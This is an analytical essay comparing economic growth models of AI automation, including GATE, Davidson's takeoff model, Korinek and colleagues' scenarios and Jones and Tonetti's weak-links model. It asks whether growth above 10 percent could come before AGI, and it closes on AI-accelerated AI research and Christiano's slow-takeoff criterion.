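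Potlogea and Ho list several reasons why real investors spend so much less. AI companies may expect to keep little of the value they create, or may fear regulation and special taxes on high profits. Some tasks need robots whose cost nobody knows. Investors may also copy one another. Potlogea and Ho concede that GATE may be wrong in a way that investors can see, but still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

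The discrepancy also matters for the growth results. AI takes over tasks quickly in GATE because the planner invests heavily in it. If actual investment is a small fraction of what the model calls for, the share of tasks AI can do will rise more slowly, and growth at 30 or 40 percent automation will be lower than the model predicts. Even with the frictions, first-year investment in the model is about $16 trillion, so the 12 percent result describes an economy that invests on a scale nobody has yet attempted.

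Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of 23 percent growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell points out that growth across all sectors, including those in which people mine ore by hand, would have to average around that rate. Their more basic objection is that GATE's settings hardly allow for a future without rapid growth. Benzell chose the largest compute requirement the online version accepts, 10⁴¹ operations, and still found world growth of 10 percent by 2030. Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which AI takes over tasks, which delayed the surge in growth by only a year, from 2027 to 2028. A forecaster can't use a model to judge how likely fast growth is if almost any choice of inputs produces it.

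They also object that GATE uses one σ for every pair of tasks. That σ has to describe how well trimming hedges substitutes for driving a bus, and Benzell doubts that anyone could estimate it. Fradkin admits that macroeconomists routinely make this simplification, but he gives an example of how it could mislead. Software now transcribes their podcast, but they would probably have published no transcript without it, so counting transcription as a fully automated task would overstate how much labour AI had freed.

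Some of their criticisms are mistaken. They call the automation curve a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, but the formula in *GATE* is a straight line on a logarithmic scale between two thresholds. Benzell also says he has no idea where the initial 10 percent of automated tasks comes from, but the paper explains that the number is set so that the model's spending on computing matches the actual share of GDP. Their larger point still holds, because nobody has measured the slope of the line or where it ends.

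In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praises GATE's treatment of hardware and software but worries about its constant σ. AI that starts by doing routine work for experienced professionals makes them more valuable, but later versions may supervise or replace them. He thinks GATE's qualitative predictions could be fragile if σ changes as AI advances. He also notes that GATE leaves out the new tasks people may invent as AI takes over old ones. New human tasks would slow the rise in f that produces the fast growth.

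Golub says his only real disagreement is with the idea that labour accumulates. He argues that users switch digital workers on and off as needed, while the economy accumulates algorithms and chips. This matters because chips lose about 30 percent of their value every year, so an economy that stopped investing would lose most of its digital workforce within a few years.

Both reviews question the model's use of a planner. A planner never duplicates work, but several AI companies train similar models at the same time. Benzell would divide training compute by the number of leading laboratories, though he allows that this might mean a delay of only a year because compute grows so quickly. Golub responds to the general objection to planners by saying that a planner and a perfectly functioning market would make the same choices, apart from research benefits that companies can't capture. He adds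 that companies also ignore the dangers their research creates, so it isn't clear that they do too little research.

Potlogea and Ho answer their critics partly by observing that the objections come from opposite directions. Sceptics say GATE omits the slow spread of new technology, the difficulty of robotics and the power of large firms to restrict output. Some AI researchers say it is too cautious because AI in the model can't rapidly improve its own software without a matching expansion of the economy, and because it leaves out productivity growth from other sources.

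These objections don't all cancel out when comparing the two dates, however. Slow adoption would delay growth, and AI that improved itself before the economy expanded would bring AGI forward, so both would make the conversion gap more positive. Of the omissions on the cautious side, only the missing productivity growth would make it less positive. Epoch AI states in its guidance that GATE's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not the organisation's forecasts. GATE is more useful for understanding why growth could come first than for calculating by how many years.

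### Davidson's takeoff model

GATE's automation curve derives from Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, which estimates the time between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson began with the FLOP gap, the difference in training compute between the two, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years.

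In Davidson's model, the transition speeds itself up. Investors spend more as AI becomes useful, and AI takes over part of the research into chips and software, which makes effective compute grow faster. His central estimate for the length of the transition was about three years. GATE keeps the basic idea that more training compute automates harder tasks, but adds a planner who decides how much to invest, whereas Davidson assumed paths for spending.

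If AI takes over all cognitive work within three years, growth is fast even when weak links strongly limit output. This example again assumes that cognitive work, other human work and existing machines each account for a third of GDP, and that AI goes from doing 20 percent of cognitive work to all of it over the three years. The table gives the average extra growth per year if firms use AI as soon as it is capable and AI labour is unlimited wherever they use it.

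| What else adjusts during the three years | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 12% |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks | 10% | 20% |
| Workers move, and capital grows in step with output | 32% | 48% |

The bottom row is out of reach in practice, since at σ = 0.5 the capital stock would have to more than triple in three years. The middle row would also be very demanding for workers. But with ordinary growth of 2 percent added, five of the six cells pass 10 percent, and growth would cross that threshold before AI could do every cognitive task. Using the same method over ten years instead of three, the top row would fall to 1.5 and 3.4 percent, a noticeable but not transformative addition to growth.

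Output can keep accelerating after AI has automated all the cognitive tasks, because Davidson's model also lets AI take over the economy's other tasks as effective compute grows. The essay that put ceilings on automation built on this model, and in its version double-digit growth could begin several years before full automation.

That result depends on immediate adoption and on AI capability rising smoothly with compute, so that AI spends long periods able to do a quarter, then half, then three quarters of the work. If AI went from doing very little to doing everything in a few months, partial automation would have little time to raise growth.

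### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In their 2026 working paper for the Anthropic Institute, cited earlier, Korinek and colleagues allow for slow adoption by separating what AI can do from what firms use it for. They choose a path for each, and their model calculates the effects on the United States up to 2030. The model lacks the feedback loop at the centre of GATE because higher output does not fund better AI.

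A scenario is a set of assumptions about AI. Two of them are the share of work that AI can do and the fraction of that work that firms give it, and their product is the share of work that AI does. The others are how much productivity improves on that work, whether AI does it alone or with a person, and how many new human tasks appear.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
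| Human work that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Portion of it for which firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human work that AI does or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Portion of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
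| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

AI affects only cognitive work, so the 30 percent in the extreme scenario is almost half of the work done today by the 62 percent of workers in cognitive occupations. In the substantial scenario, growth passes 5 percent when AI can do about half of all cognitive work. That is above the dot-com boom's peak of 4.7 percent in 1999. In the modest scenario, growth never rises enough to suggest a new era.

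Growth reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario largely because so much of the change comes at the end. Every scenario begins in mid-2026 with AI doing 1.4 percent of all human work. Korinek and colleagues assume that capability and adoption follow S-shaped curves. In the extreme scenario, AI's share rises to about 3 percent at the start of 2027, 7 percent a year later, 17 percent at the start of 2029 and 30 percent at the start of 2030. Nearly half of the total gain in GDP comes in the last twelve months. In that year machines take over about 14 percent of the tasks that people were still doing, compared with 1.7 percent a year in American business since 1950.

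The size of the gain comes from a formula that approximates the change in the logarithm of output per worker. With no new human tasks, as in the extreme scenario, it is

mda + ψmd − (1 − σ)ψmda − σ(s_K/s_L)Δln r

where m is the share of work that AI can do, d is the portion that firms give it, a is the logarithm of the productivity gain and ψ is the portion of AI use that replaces workers. The symbols s_K and s_L are the initial shares of income going to capital and labour, 40 and 60 percent, and Δln r is the rise in the rental price of capital. Inserting the extreme scenario's values gives

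0.240 + 0.270 − 0.108 − 0.056 = 0.346

or a gain of about 41 percent.

The first term is the saving from doing the work more cheaply. The second and largest term comes from replacing workers with machines. It would exist even if AI were no cheaper than the people it replaced, because investors can supply the automated work by building more capital, and the displaced people can do something else. It plays the same role as digital workers in GATE. The third term subtracts for weak links, and the last subtracts for the rising price of capital, since investors can't build it fast enough to meet demand. Korinek and colleagues report a gain of 32 percent instead of 41 percent mainly because many displaced workers are still unemployed or in shrinking occupations.

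Measured productivity grows by 7.3 percent in the final year, less than half of the 15.4 percent growth in GDP. The rest comes from added capital, so the results depend heavily on the assumption about capital supply. When Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in capital's rental price increases the capital stock by 1 percent instead of 3 percent, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32 to 21 percent. If final-year growth fell in proportion, it would be about 11 percent, just above the 10 percent threshold. With an unlimited supply of capital at a constant price, the GDP gain would be 43 percent.

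In this scenario, the fast growth could last only until AI ran out of cognitive work. The model has no robots, which is largely why it ends in 2030. If its curves continued, AI would be able to do about 95 percent of cognitive work by the start of 2032, and the annual increase in the work it does would already be shrinking.

The extreme scenario requires AI to take over work at an unprecedented speed. Anthropic's companion web page, *What will our economic future look like?*, says this would probably need AI that improves itself and firms that adopt it quickly. Self-improving AI could also reach AGI sooner than the curves suggest, in which case growth of 10 percent might come only shortly before AGI, or after it.

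Anthropic reports that economists who read a draft raised other objections. Some regarded the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated changes already visible in the data. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. If they don't, the second term of the formula would be weaker, since a firm that uses AI to expand its legal department frees no lawyers for other work. More than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress, which would raise growth further.

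In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults how capable AI would become, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. They then put the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question into the model. The median implied growth rate for 2030 was 5.3 percent, and for about a quarter of these people it was around 10 percent or more. The respondents did not forecast growth themselves, and many may not have realised what their answers implied. Still, in this model, some ordinary people's beliefs about AI imply fast growth before AGI.

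### What puts growth first in these models

In all three models, growth can rise before full automation because growth depends on how quickly machines take over work, while full automation depends on how much they have taken over in total. Machines can be taking over work quickly when they still do only a modest share of it, and the economy benefits from each task as it is automated.

For growth to rise before full automation, investors must also be able to add enough capital to do the work that AI takes over from people. In GATE they add chips, in Davidson's model they add computing power, and in the Anthropic Institute's model they add capital of every kind. If capital expanded slowly, as in the low-supply version of the extreme scenario, the same amount of automation would produce less growth, and more of the gain would go to the owners of existing machines.

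All three models also assume that automation affects the economy before machines can do every task. In GATE and in Davidson's model, firms use AI almost as soon as it can help, and Korinek and colleagues assume that adoption reaches 60 percent by 2030 in their extreme scenario. Weak links reduce the gain from automating each task in each model, but σ is high enough that the remaining tasks do not cancel that gain.

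Most of the disagreement with people who expect growth to stay near its trend is therefore about how fast automation will proceed. When σ is 0.5 and workers and capital adjust fully, 10 percent growth from automation alone requires machines to take over about 5 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, nearly three times the historical pace.

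## Models in which the remaining tasks hold growth down

Income per person in the United States has kept growing at about 2 percent a year through electrification, the combustion engine, computers and the internet. Economists have built models to explain why none of these waves of automation changed the rate, and used them to estimate how different AI would have to be to change it.

### Steady growth as automation spreads

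Aghion, Jones and Jones set out one such model in their 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They hold the productivity of people and machines at each task fixed and choose the pace at which tasks pass from people to machines. Growth then depends on that pace.

Suppose σ is 0.3 and machines take over 1.4 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. The workers who lose those tasks move to the rest, so labour per remaining task rises. If capital grows in step, the earlier expression for concentrating labour on fewer tasks implies that output per worker grows by 1.4 / (1 − 0.3) = 2 percent a year. People do half of their original tasks after 50 years, a quarter after 100 and an eighth after 150. Growth stays at 2 percent throughout because each year's automation covers a smaller part of the economy, but the remaining tasks matter more, and the two effects cancel.

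The division of income can stay steady too. Automation raises the share of income going to machine owners by giving machines more tasks, while improvements in machines lower that share by making machine work cheaper. Jones and Tonetti credit Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu with showing in 2024 that these forces can balance even when automation is far from complete.

Steady growth in such a model requires a steady pace of automation. If machines took over 2.8 percent of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1.4 percent, growth would be 4 percent. If AI completely automated the production of both goods and ideas, growth could explode, because no slow human task would remain.

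### The gain from switching to machines

Jones and Tonetti measured the past pace of automation and built a model of its future pace. The figures below come from their March 2026 draft, which they call preliminary. The National Bureau of Economic Research has since issued a newer version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), whose figures may differ.

In their model, a firm gives a task to machines once

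ψₖ / ψₗ ≥ r / w

where ψₖ is the amount of the task a machine does in an hour, ψₗ is the amount a worker does, r is the hourly cost of the machine and w is the hourly wage. (This r is a price, not the exponent in the production function.) Suppose that a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes 20 invoices, so each invoice costs $1.50. A machine that rents for $6 an hour becomes competitive when it can process four invoices an hour, a fifth of the clerk's speed. Better machines bring the switch closer, and so do rising wages.

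The firm saves nothing on the day it switches, because both methods cost the same then. Jones and Tonetti therefore give "zero" as one answer to how much growth comes from automation. The savings come later, as the machine improves. If it improves by 4 percent a year and the clerk would not have improved at all, an invoice costs about $1 after ten years.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti divide the growth of total factor productivity (TFP, output per unit of capital and labour combined) into two parts:

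TFP growth = b + s × d

Here b is the baseline (general productivity improvements plus people's improvement at their own tasks), s is capital's share of income, and d is how much faster machines improve than people.

According to official statistics, TFP in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and s averaged 35 percent. Jones and Tonetti derive b from output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, which grew by 2.3 percent a year. At σ = 0.3, machines taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year should alone have raised this measure by about 2.4 percent a year, so b can be at most −0.1 percent. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

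This calculation assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard, such as complicated mathematics, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. If firms had instead automated tasks that used little labour, each automated task would have freed fewer workers, and automation would explain less of past growth.

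They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Machine work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, when its actual share was 42 percent. Further improvements in machines would then have added almost nothing to output. In this calculation, TFP growth falls by at least 87 percent, to less than 0.2 percent a year.

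The percentages are lower for single industries. Freezing automation in 1987 removes about half of later TFP growth in retail and software, 57 percent in motor vehicles and 20 percent in computers. Jones and Tonetti explain that the later freeze left less time for the losses to build up. They assume that machines would have improved just as fast even with no new tasks to take over, though they acknowledge that inventors would probably have changed what they worked on.

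The estimate of 1.7 percent a year is based on the ChatGPT measurements described earlier. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants instead, but the assistants would have needed a long set of rules to judge tasks consistently. Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to list only tasks that people could do and that existed both in 1950 and today, and they counted every task equally.

In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this method the key "weak link" in their results, and the March figures support that assessment. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that freezing automation would have mattered much. The results also depend on σ. Freezing automation would have removed at least 57 percent of total growth at σ = 0.1 and at least 134 percent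 at σ = 0.5, and a loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen.

The estimate of automation's contribution to past growth has also changed. The January draft concludes that freezing automation would have removed essentially all TFP growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts the contribution at around half. In March the figure was 87 percent. Every estimate makes automation a major source of ordinary 2 percent growth, so AI must automate faster than past technology did to raise the growth rate.

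### From ideas to machines and back

The forward-looking part of the model is a feedback loop. Each year society spends a fixed share of output on research. Research adds to the stock of ideas Q, ideas make machines more productive, and better machines take over more tasks. This automation raises output, which funds more research.

The equation for new ideas is

dQ/dt = q × R^λ × Q^φ

where R is research spending and q is a constant. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2. The negative φ means that ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, and with these values the stock of ideas can grow steadily by 1 percent a year only if research spending grows by 3 percent.

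Every 1 percent increase in ideas raises the productivity of machines by the same proportion at every task, but machines start out much worse at some tasks than at others. As ideas accumulate and wages rise, firms automate more tasks, starting with those machines do best. Wiring an old building might be among the last.

In the model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research, and the tasks that hold back production hold back research equally. The model therefore does not let AI speed up AI research before the rest of the economy.

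Jones and Tonetti run this model with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have in private business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

| | Historical pattern | Computer-industry pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement of machines relative to people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
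| Gain in machine productivity from 1% more ideas | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| Remaining human tasks that machines take over in the first year | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |

Under the historical pattern, people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2 percent. Growth on that path seems to reach 2.5 percent somewhat before 2075, but either way it stays far below any threshold of interest for most of the century.

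Automation may explain little of even this small acceleration. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year. Since the baseline b is about −0.1, other influences on productivity must be subtracting 0.6 percent a year. In the simulation this drag slowly fades to zero, which would add about 0.6 points to growth, enough to account for the entire rise from 2.0 to 2.5 percent.

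If the whole economy follows the computer industry's pattern, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so this means only that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. The model's other dates assume that growth started at 4.2 percent in 2020, which is faster than the American economy grew, so they are better read as intervals from the starting year. If the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry in 2027, growth of income per person would pass 6 percent around 2037 and approach 10 percent around 2047. The model also assumes population growth of 1 percent a year, so GDP growth would pass 10 percent at about the same time.

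Later versions are somewhat more optimistic. In slides from May 2026, Jones starts growth in the fast case, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", at 4.7 percent. According to a Bayesian Investor blog post about a draft later than March's, growth in that case reaches 13 percent by 2040, and σ is 0.2 instead of 0.3.

### Three endings

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the hardest tasks. Jones and Tonetti try three possibilities:

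- **Machines eventually do every task.** Output then depends only on machines, which investors can multiply, and growth explodes. Capital's share of income rises to 100 percent.
- **People always do 3 percent of tasks.** Growth rises for a long time and then falls to the 0.5 percent a year at which people improve, a quarter of the present rate. Labour's share of income rises to 100 percent, because everything machines make is nearly free.
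- **The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.** Capital's share settles at about 36 percent, and growth keeps rising for a very long time.

Their candidates for the permanently human tasks are running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night, though they claim only that people will do these for at least several decades.

If automation follows the historical pattern, the three growth paths look the same for about 75 years. People did about 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If that share falls by 1.7 percent a year, it will take over a century to reach 3 percent, and a limit at 3 percent will have little effect until then. A forecaster who trusts the historical pattern can therefore ignore whether people will always do some tasks, at least in this century. If automation follows the computer-industry pattern, the question matters by mid-century, because at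 4 percent a year or more the economy approaches the limit within a few decades.

### The measure of increasing returns

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in one number, Φ (phi), for the case where the human share shrinks without disappearing. Φ measures how much output per person eventually rises after a 1 percent rise in total output has passed through research, machines and investment. Growth settles at a constant rate if Φ is below 1, because each round of the loop is weaker than the last, and explodes if Φ is above 1, because each round is stronger.

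The formula is

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θₗ + θₖ × s/(1 − s))

where θₖ and θₗ are the percentage gains in machine and human productivity from 1 percent more ideas, and s is capital's long-run share of income. With λ = 1, φ = −2, θₗ = 0.5 and s = 0.363, it gives

- ⅓ × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95 for the historical pattern
- ⅓ × (0.5 + 9.96 × 0.57) = 2.06 for the computer-industry pattern.

When Φ is below 1, long-run growth of income per person is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. In the historical pattern, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 percent, so long-run growth is 0.95 × 1 / 0.05 = 19 percent a year. That is close to explosive, but the economy approaches this rate so slowly that growth is still below 3 percent late in this century.

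Because 0.95 is so near 1, long-run growth in the slow case depends on small differences in inputs that nobody has measured well. If capital's share stayed at its 2023 level of 42 percent instead of settling at 36 percent, Φ would be 1.16 and growth would eventually explode. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that links Φ to the pace of automation. If that pace was half of what ChatGPT estimated, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth would be 1.3 percent, below today's rate. If people's own improvement at their tasks made up part of the difference, as it might, long-run growth could be about 3.4 percent.

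The near future depends on them much less. When Φ is above 1, the explosion in a simplified version of the model comes after 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. With Φ at 2.06 and g at 4.2 percent, that formula gives 23 years, but the explosion takes nearly 40 years in the full simulation because the last weak links disappear slowly. With Φ at 1.16 and g at 2 percent, the formula gives about 300 years.

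### Growth before the last task falls

In the weak-links model, growth rises from the beginning in both sets of simulations. It keeps rising even in the scenario where people always keep some of the work, though a shrinking share, and the last task is never automated. The model therefore does not support the claim, sometimes used to summarise the weak-links view, that growth stays flat until full automation.

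The share of tasks left to people is also a poor guide to growth at a given moment. On the computer-industry pattern, if machines took over a constant 4 percent of the remaining tasks a year, people would still do about 10 percent of all tasks in 2040, when income per person is growing by nearly 10 percent a year. On the historical pattern, they would do about 8 percent in 2075, when growth is 2.5 percent. The true shares would be a little lower, since the pace rises in both cases. As in GATE, growth depends on how fast machines take over work, so it is four times faster in the first economy even though people do more of the work there.

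These rates imply rough earliest dates for AGI. If half of the tasks that people still do are cognitive, machines can't do all the cognitive work until the human share has halved from 19 percent. That takes about 41 years if the share falls by 1.7 percent a year, and about 17 years at 4 percent. In the slow case, AGI would arrive in the 2060s at the earliest, unless it existed sooner but cost too much to use, and growth would still be about 2.5 percent. In the fast case, it would arrive around 2040 at the earliest, with growth already near 10 percent. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 therefore can't simply combine that date with the slow growth path of the historical pattern, because that pattern assumes AI takes over work much more gradually.

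In the essay cited earlier, Jones expects growth to accelerate once the vast majority of weak links are gone, even if some remain. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay as published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he adds that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if machines eventually do nearly all of them. He considers both rapid acceleration and business as usual possible over the next 25 to 30 years and expects something in between. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since June 2026, though according to the note published with the essay, Anthropic first approached him when the essay was already in proofs.

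He uses radiology to show how weak links work in a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. He uses self-driving cars to show how long the last tasks can take to automate. More than 20 years have passed since the American defence research agency DARPA held a robot car race in 2005.

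### Physical work as a lasting bottleneck

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, including the ones that people might keep for their own reasons. *We Won't Be Missed*, a 2025 paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, divides work into bottleneck work, which output needs to keep growing freely, and supplementary work, which is everything else. If doormen's work is supplementary, people can go on employing them forever without slowing growth.

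Restrepo assumes that AGI can do any human task given enough computing power. Bara (2025) explains in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that machines in that model eventually take over all bottleneck work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. How long the need for human work holds growth back therefore depends on how fast computing expands.

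Bara objects that physical tasks may need far more computing than cognitive ones. He cites estimates of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second for a language model to reason and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for a robot to handle objects in real time. In his numerical example, physical work needs ten million times as much computing per human hour as cognitive work, and the supply of computing grows by about 22 percent a year. Under these assumptions, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

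Those two dates are unreliable because Bara starts with 10²² operations a year, although he earlier gives the same number as the world's capacity per second. The error doesn't affect the interval between them, which depends only on the difference in computing requirements and the growth of computing. The interval is about 80 years in his example, but would be 23 if computing doubled every year. With the smallest difference his cited estimates allow, a factor of a hundred, it would be 23 years at his growth rate and under 7 with annual doubling. Robot software that needed less computing would shorten the interval, and a shortage of robot bodies, which the model leaves out, would lengthen it.

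He also considers physical tasks that machines can never do at any cost. Such a limit is hard to justify as a law of nature, because human bodies are physical systems that do these tasks using very little energy. It is more plausible that the cost of having machines do them stays too high for many decades.

Growth can be fast even if physical bottlenecks last. Bara's production function gives cognitive and physical work fixed shares of spending, which corresponds to σ = 1. If each gets half and computing grows by 22 percent a year, output grows by about 10 percent a year, even though people do all the physical work and never get better at it. With σ at 0.3, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which human physical work grows. Physical bottlenecks therefore delay the speed-up in growth until after AGI only if physical and cognitive work are poor substitutes, as most estimates of σ suggest,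 and only once the first burst of growth from automating cognitive work has passed.

### Whether AI breaks the historical pattern

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the logic of weak links but deny that the past shows how long they will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that a growth economist ten years ago would have recognised every building block of their model. He calls the model a reasonable account of past growth but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to be different.

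One of his objections is that companies will aim their research at bottlenecks. In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task, but a company that automated an expensive bottleneck would profit greatly. That incentive also existed in 1950, so the historical pace of 1.7 percent a year already includes whatever inventors achieved by aiming at bottlenecks. The objection matters only if AI makes research easier to aim, as a general-purpose system that can learn many tasks might.

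Coey also thinks that AI could make ideas easier to find by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. In the model, this would raise φ or λ. Raising φ from −2 to −1 increases Φ on the historical pattern from 0.95 to 1.43, so growth explodes instead of settling. But the simplified formula puts the explosion more than a century away if growth starts at 2 percent. Better research affects long-run growth much more than growth over the next few decades, unless AI also speeds up the automation of tasks directly.

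He also proposes adding digital workers, a separate stock of AI labour that grows through investment and does tasks alongside people and ordinary machines. But machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task and accumulate through investment. A separate stock of digital workers would matter only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if their numbers could grow faster than other capital. AGI would meet the first condition for cognitive tasks and produce the large one-time rise in output that the static formula describes, but physical tasks would remain.

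His point about people and machines working together is harder to assess. In the model, each task belongs either to people or to machines, so better machines never make an electrician better at wiring. If AI tools did make people better at the tasks they keep, the weak links would strengthen without being automated. Jones and Tonetti's accounts suggest that people have improved very little at their remaining tasks since 1950. But they also told ChatGPT to split partly automated tasks into subtasks, so the accounts probably count some of the help workers got from tools as automation. If AI raised people's improvement from 0.5 to 2 percent a year, growth in the scenario where some tasks stay human permanently would fall back to 2 percent instead of 0.5.

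Coey's most serious objection is that the model can't represent AI that improves AI. The model treats research as a single activity that grows with the whole economy, so AI research can't advance quickly while construction and health care stay the same. If AI research did advance this way, AGI would arrive much earlier than the model allows, possibly before most of the economy had changed at all. Coey admits that proposing extensions is much easier than building them, and his post contains no growth forecast.

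The blogger Bayesian Investor forecasts that AI and robots will outperform people by about 2030 at every task needed for growth. The forecast relies on a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which shows that the length of tasks AI can complete is increasing rapidly. Bayesian Investor extends this trend to physical work. According to the blogger, robot software now mostly needs more computing and data, and the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering.

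Jones's slow growth depends on how fast machines improve as well as on the low σ, which the post treats as almost the whole explanation. Both of his simulated patterns use σ = 0.3, but machines improve faster in one of them, and its growth explodes before 2060. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over about 18 percent of the remaining human tasks annually, more than four times the computer industry's pace and more than ten times that of American business since 1950. Ten years at that speed would reduce the human share of tasks from 19 percent to 3 percent. The forecast of 30 percent growth by 2040 is therefore consistent with the model, even without complete automation, but it requires tasks to be automated at an unprecedented pace.

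The blogger is right that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Their estimates show the pace of automation rising substantially in software, which is some evidence for a break, while the pace in retail was below 1 percent a year. There is less support for extending the argument from cognitive to physical tasks. METR's chart measures mainly work on a computer, and the post's evidence on robots is two papers about teaching robot arms to handle objects. That is far from showing that a robot could rewire a house for less than an electrician charges.

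Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once no weak link involves human labour. That would be true if every remaining input could grow as fast as investors wanted. But in the same post, Bayesian Investor expects other weak links after 2030, such as energy, and σ would then determine how much a slow-growing energy supply limits everything else. Growth could still be much faster than today, since people can build power plants faster than they can raise and train workers.

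## When AI research runs ahead of the economy

In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI can't speed up AI research before it speeds up the rest of the economy, but AI companies are trying to automate their own research first. If they succeed, AI could improve so quickly that AGI arrives while most firms are still learning to use much weaker systems. The conversion gap would then be positive even if those weaker systems were very productive.

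Suppose firms need four years to put a new AI system to full use. AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive work appears in 2027, AI that can do half appears in 2030, and AGI appears in 2033. When AGI arrives, the economy has had the full benefit of the 2027 system for two years and is close to full use of the 2030 one. Now suppose AI speeds up AI research, so that the second system appears in 2028 and AGI in 2029. Each system is as useful as before and firms adopt it just as fast, but AGI now arrives two years before they have fully adopted even the first one.

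Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, give several reasons in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to expect AI research to speed up before the wider economy. The work is almost entirely digital and has many clear measures of success. The leading company gains a large commercial advantage, and AI companies know their own working methods better than anyone else's. Software improvements also feed back quickly, because a company can use a better model to develop its successor almost at once, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured.

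### Christiano's doubling criterion

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects the opposite, and GDP figures could test his view. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he describes a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of 19 percent a year, so growth would pass 10 percent some time before the year of 100 percent growth.

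His reason is that weaker AI systems arrive before stronger ones and are already valuable. He expects them to transform the world radically before anyone builds powerful AGI, and thinks people who expect a fast takeoff mainly disagree with him about this earlier period. If he is right and AGI is what makes output double in a year, growth passes 10 percent before AGI arrives, so the gap is negative at that threshold. But a slow takeoff takes years, so for the first one-year doubling to begin in 2031, growth would have to average 19 percent from 2027 until then, up from about 3 percent now.

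Whether the criterion holds depends on how fast AI's output grows and how well it replaces human output. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, and AI produces 1 unit in year 0 and triples its output every year. The "simple sum" column below adds human and AI output. The other columns assume that AI can do only half of the economy's tasks, weighted by spending, and that σ between the two halves is 0.5.

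| Year | AI output | Simple sum | Growth of simple sum | Half the tasks stay human, workers move | Half the tasks stay human, workers stay put |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | | 101 | 101 |
| 1 | 3 | 103 | 2% | 103 | 103 |
| 2 | 9 | 109 | 6% | 109 | 108 |
| 3 | 27 | 127 | 17% | 127 | 121 |
| 4 | 81 | 181 | 43% | 181 | 145 |
| 5 | 243 | 343 | 90% | 283 | 171 |
| 6 | 729 | 829 | 142% | 352 | 188 |

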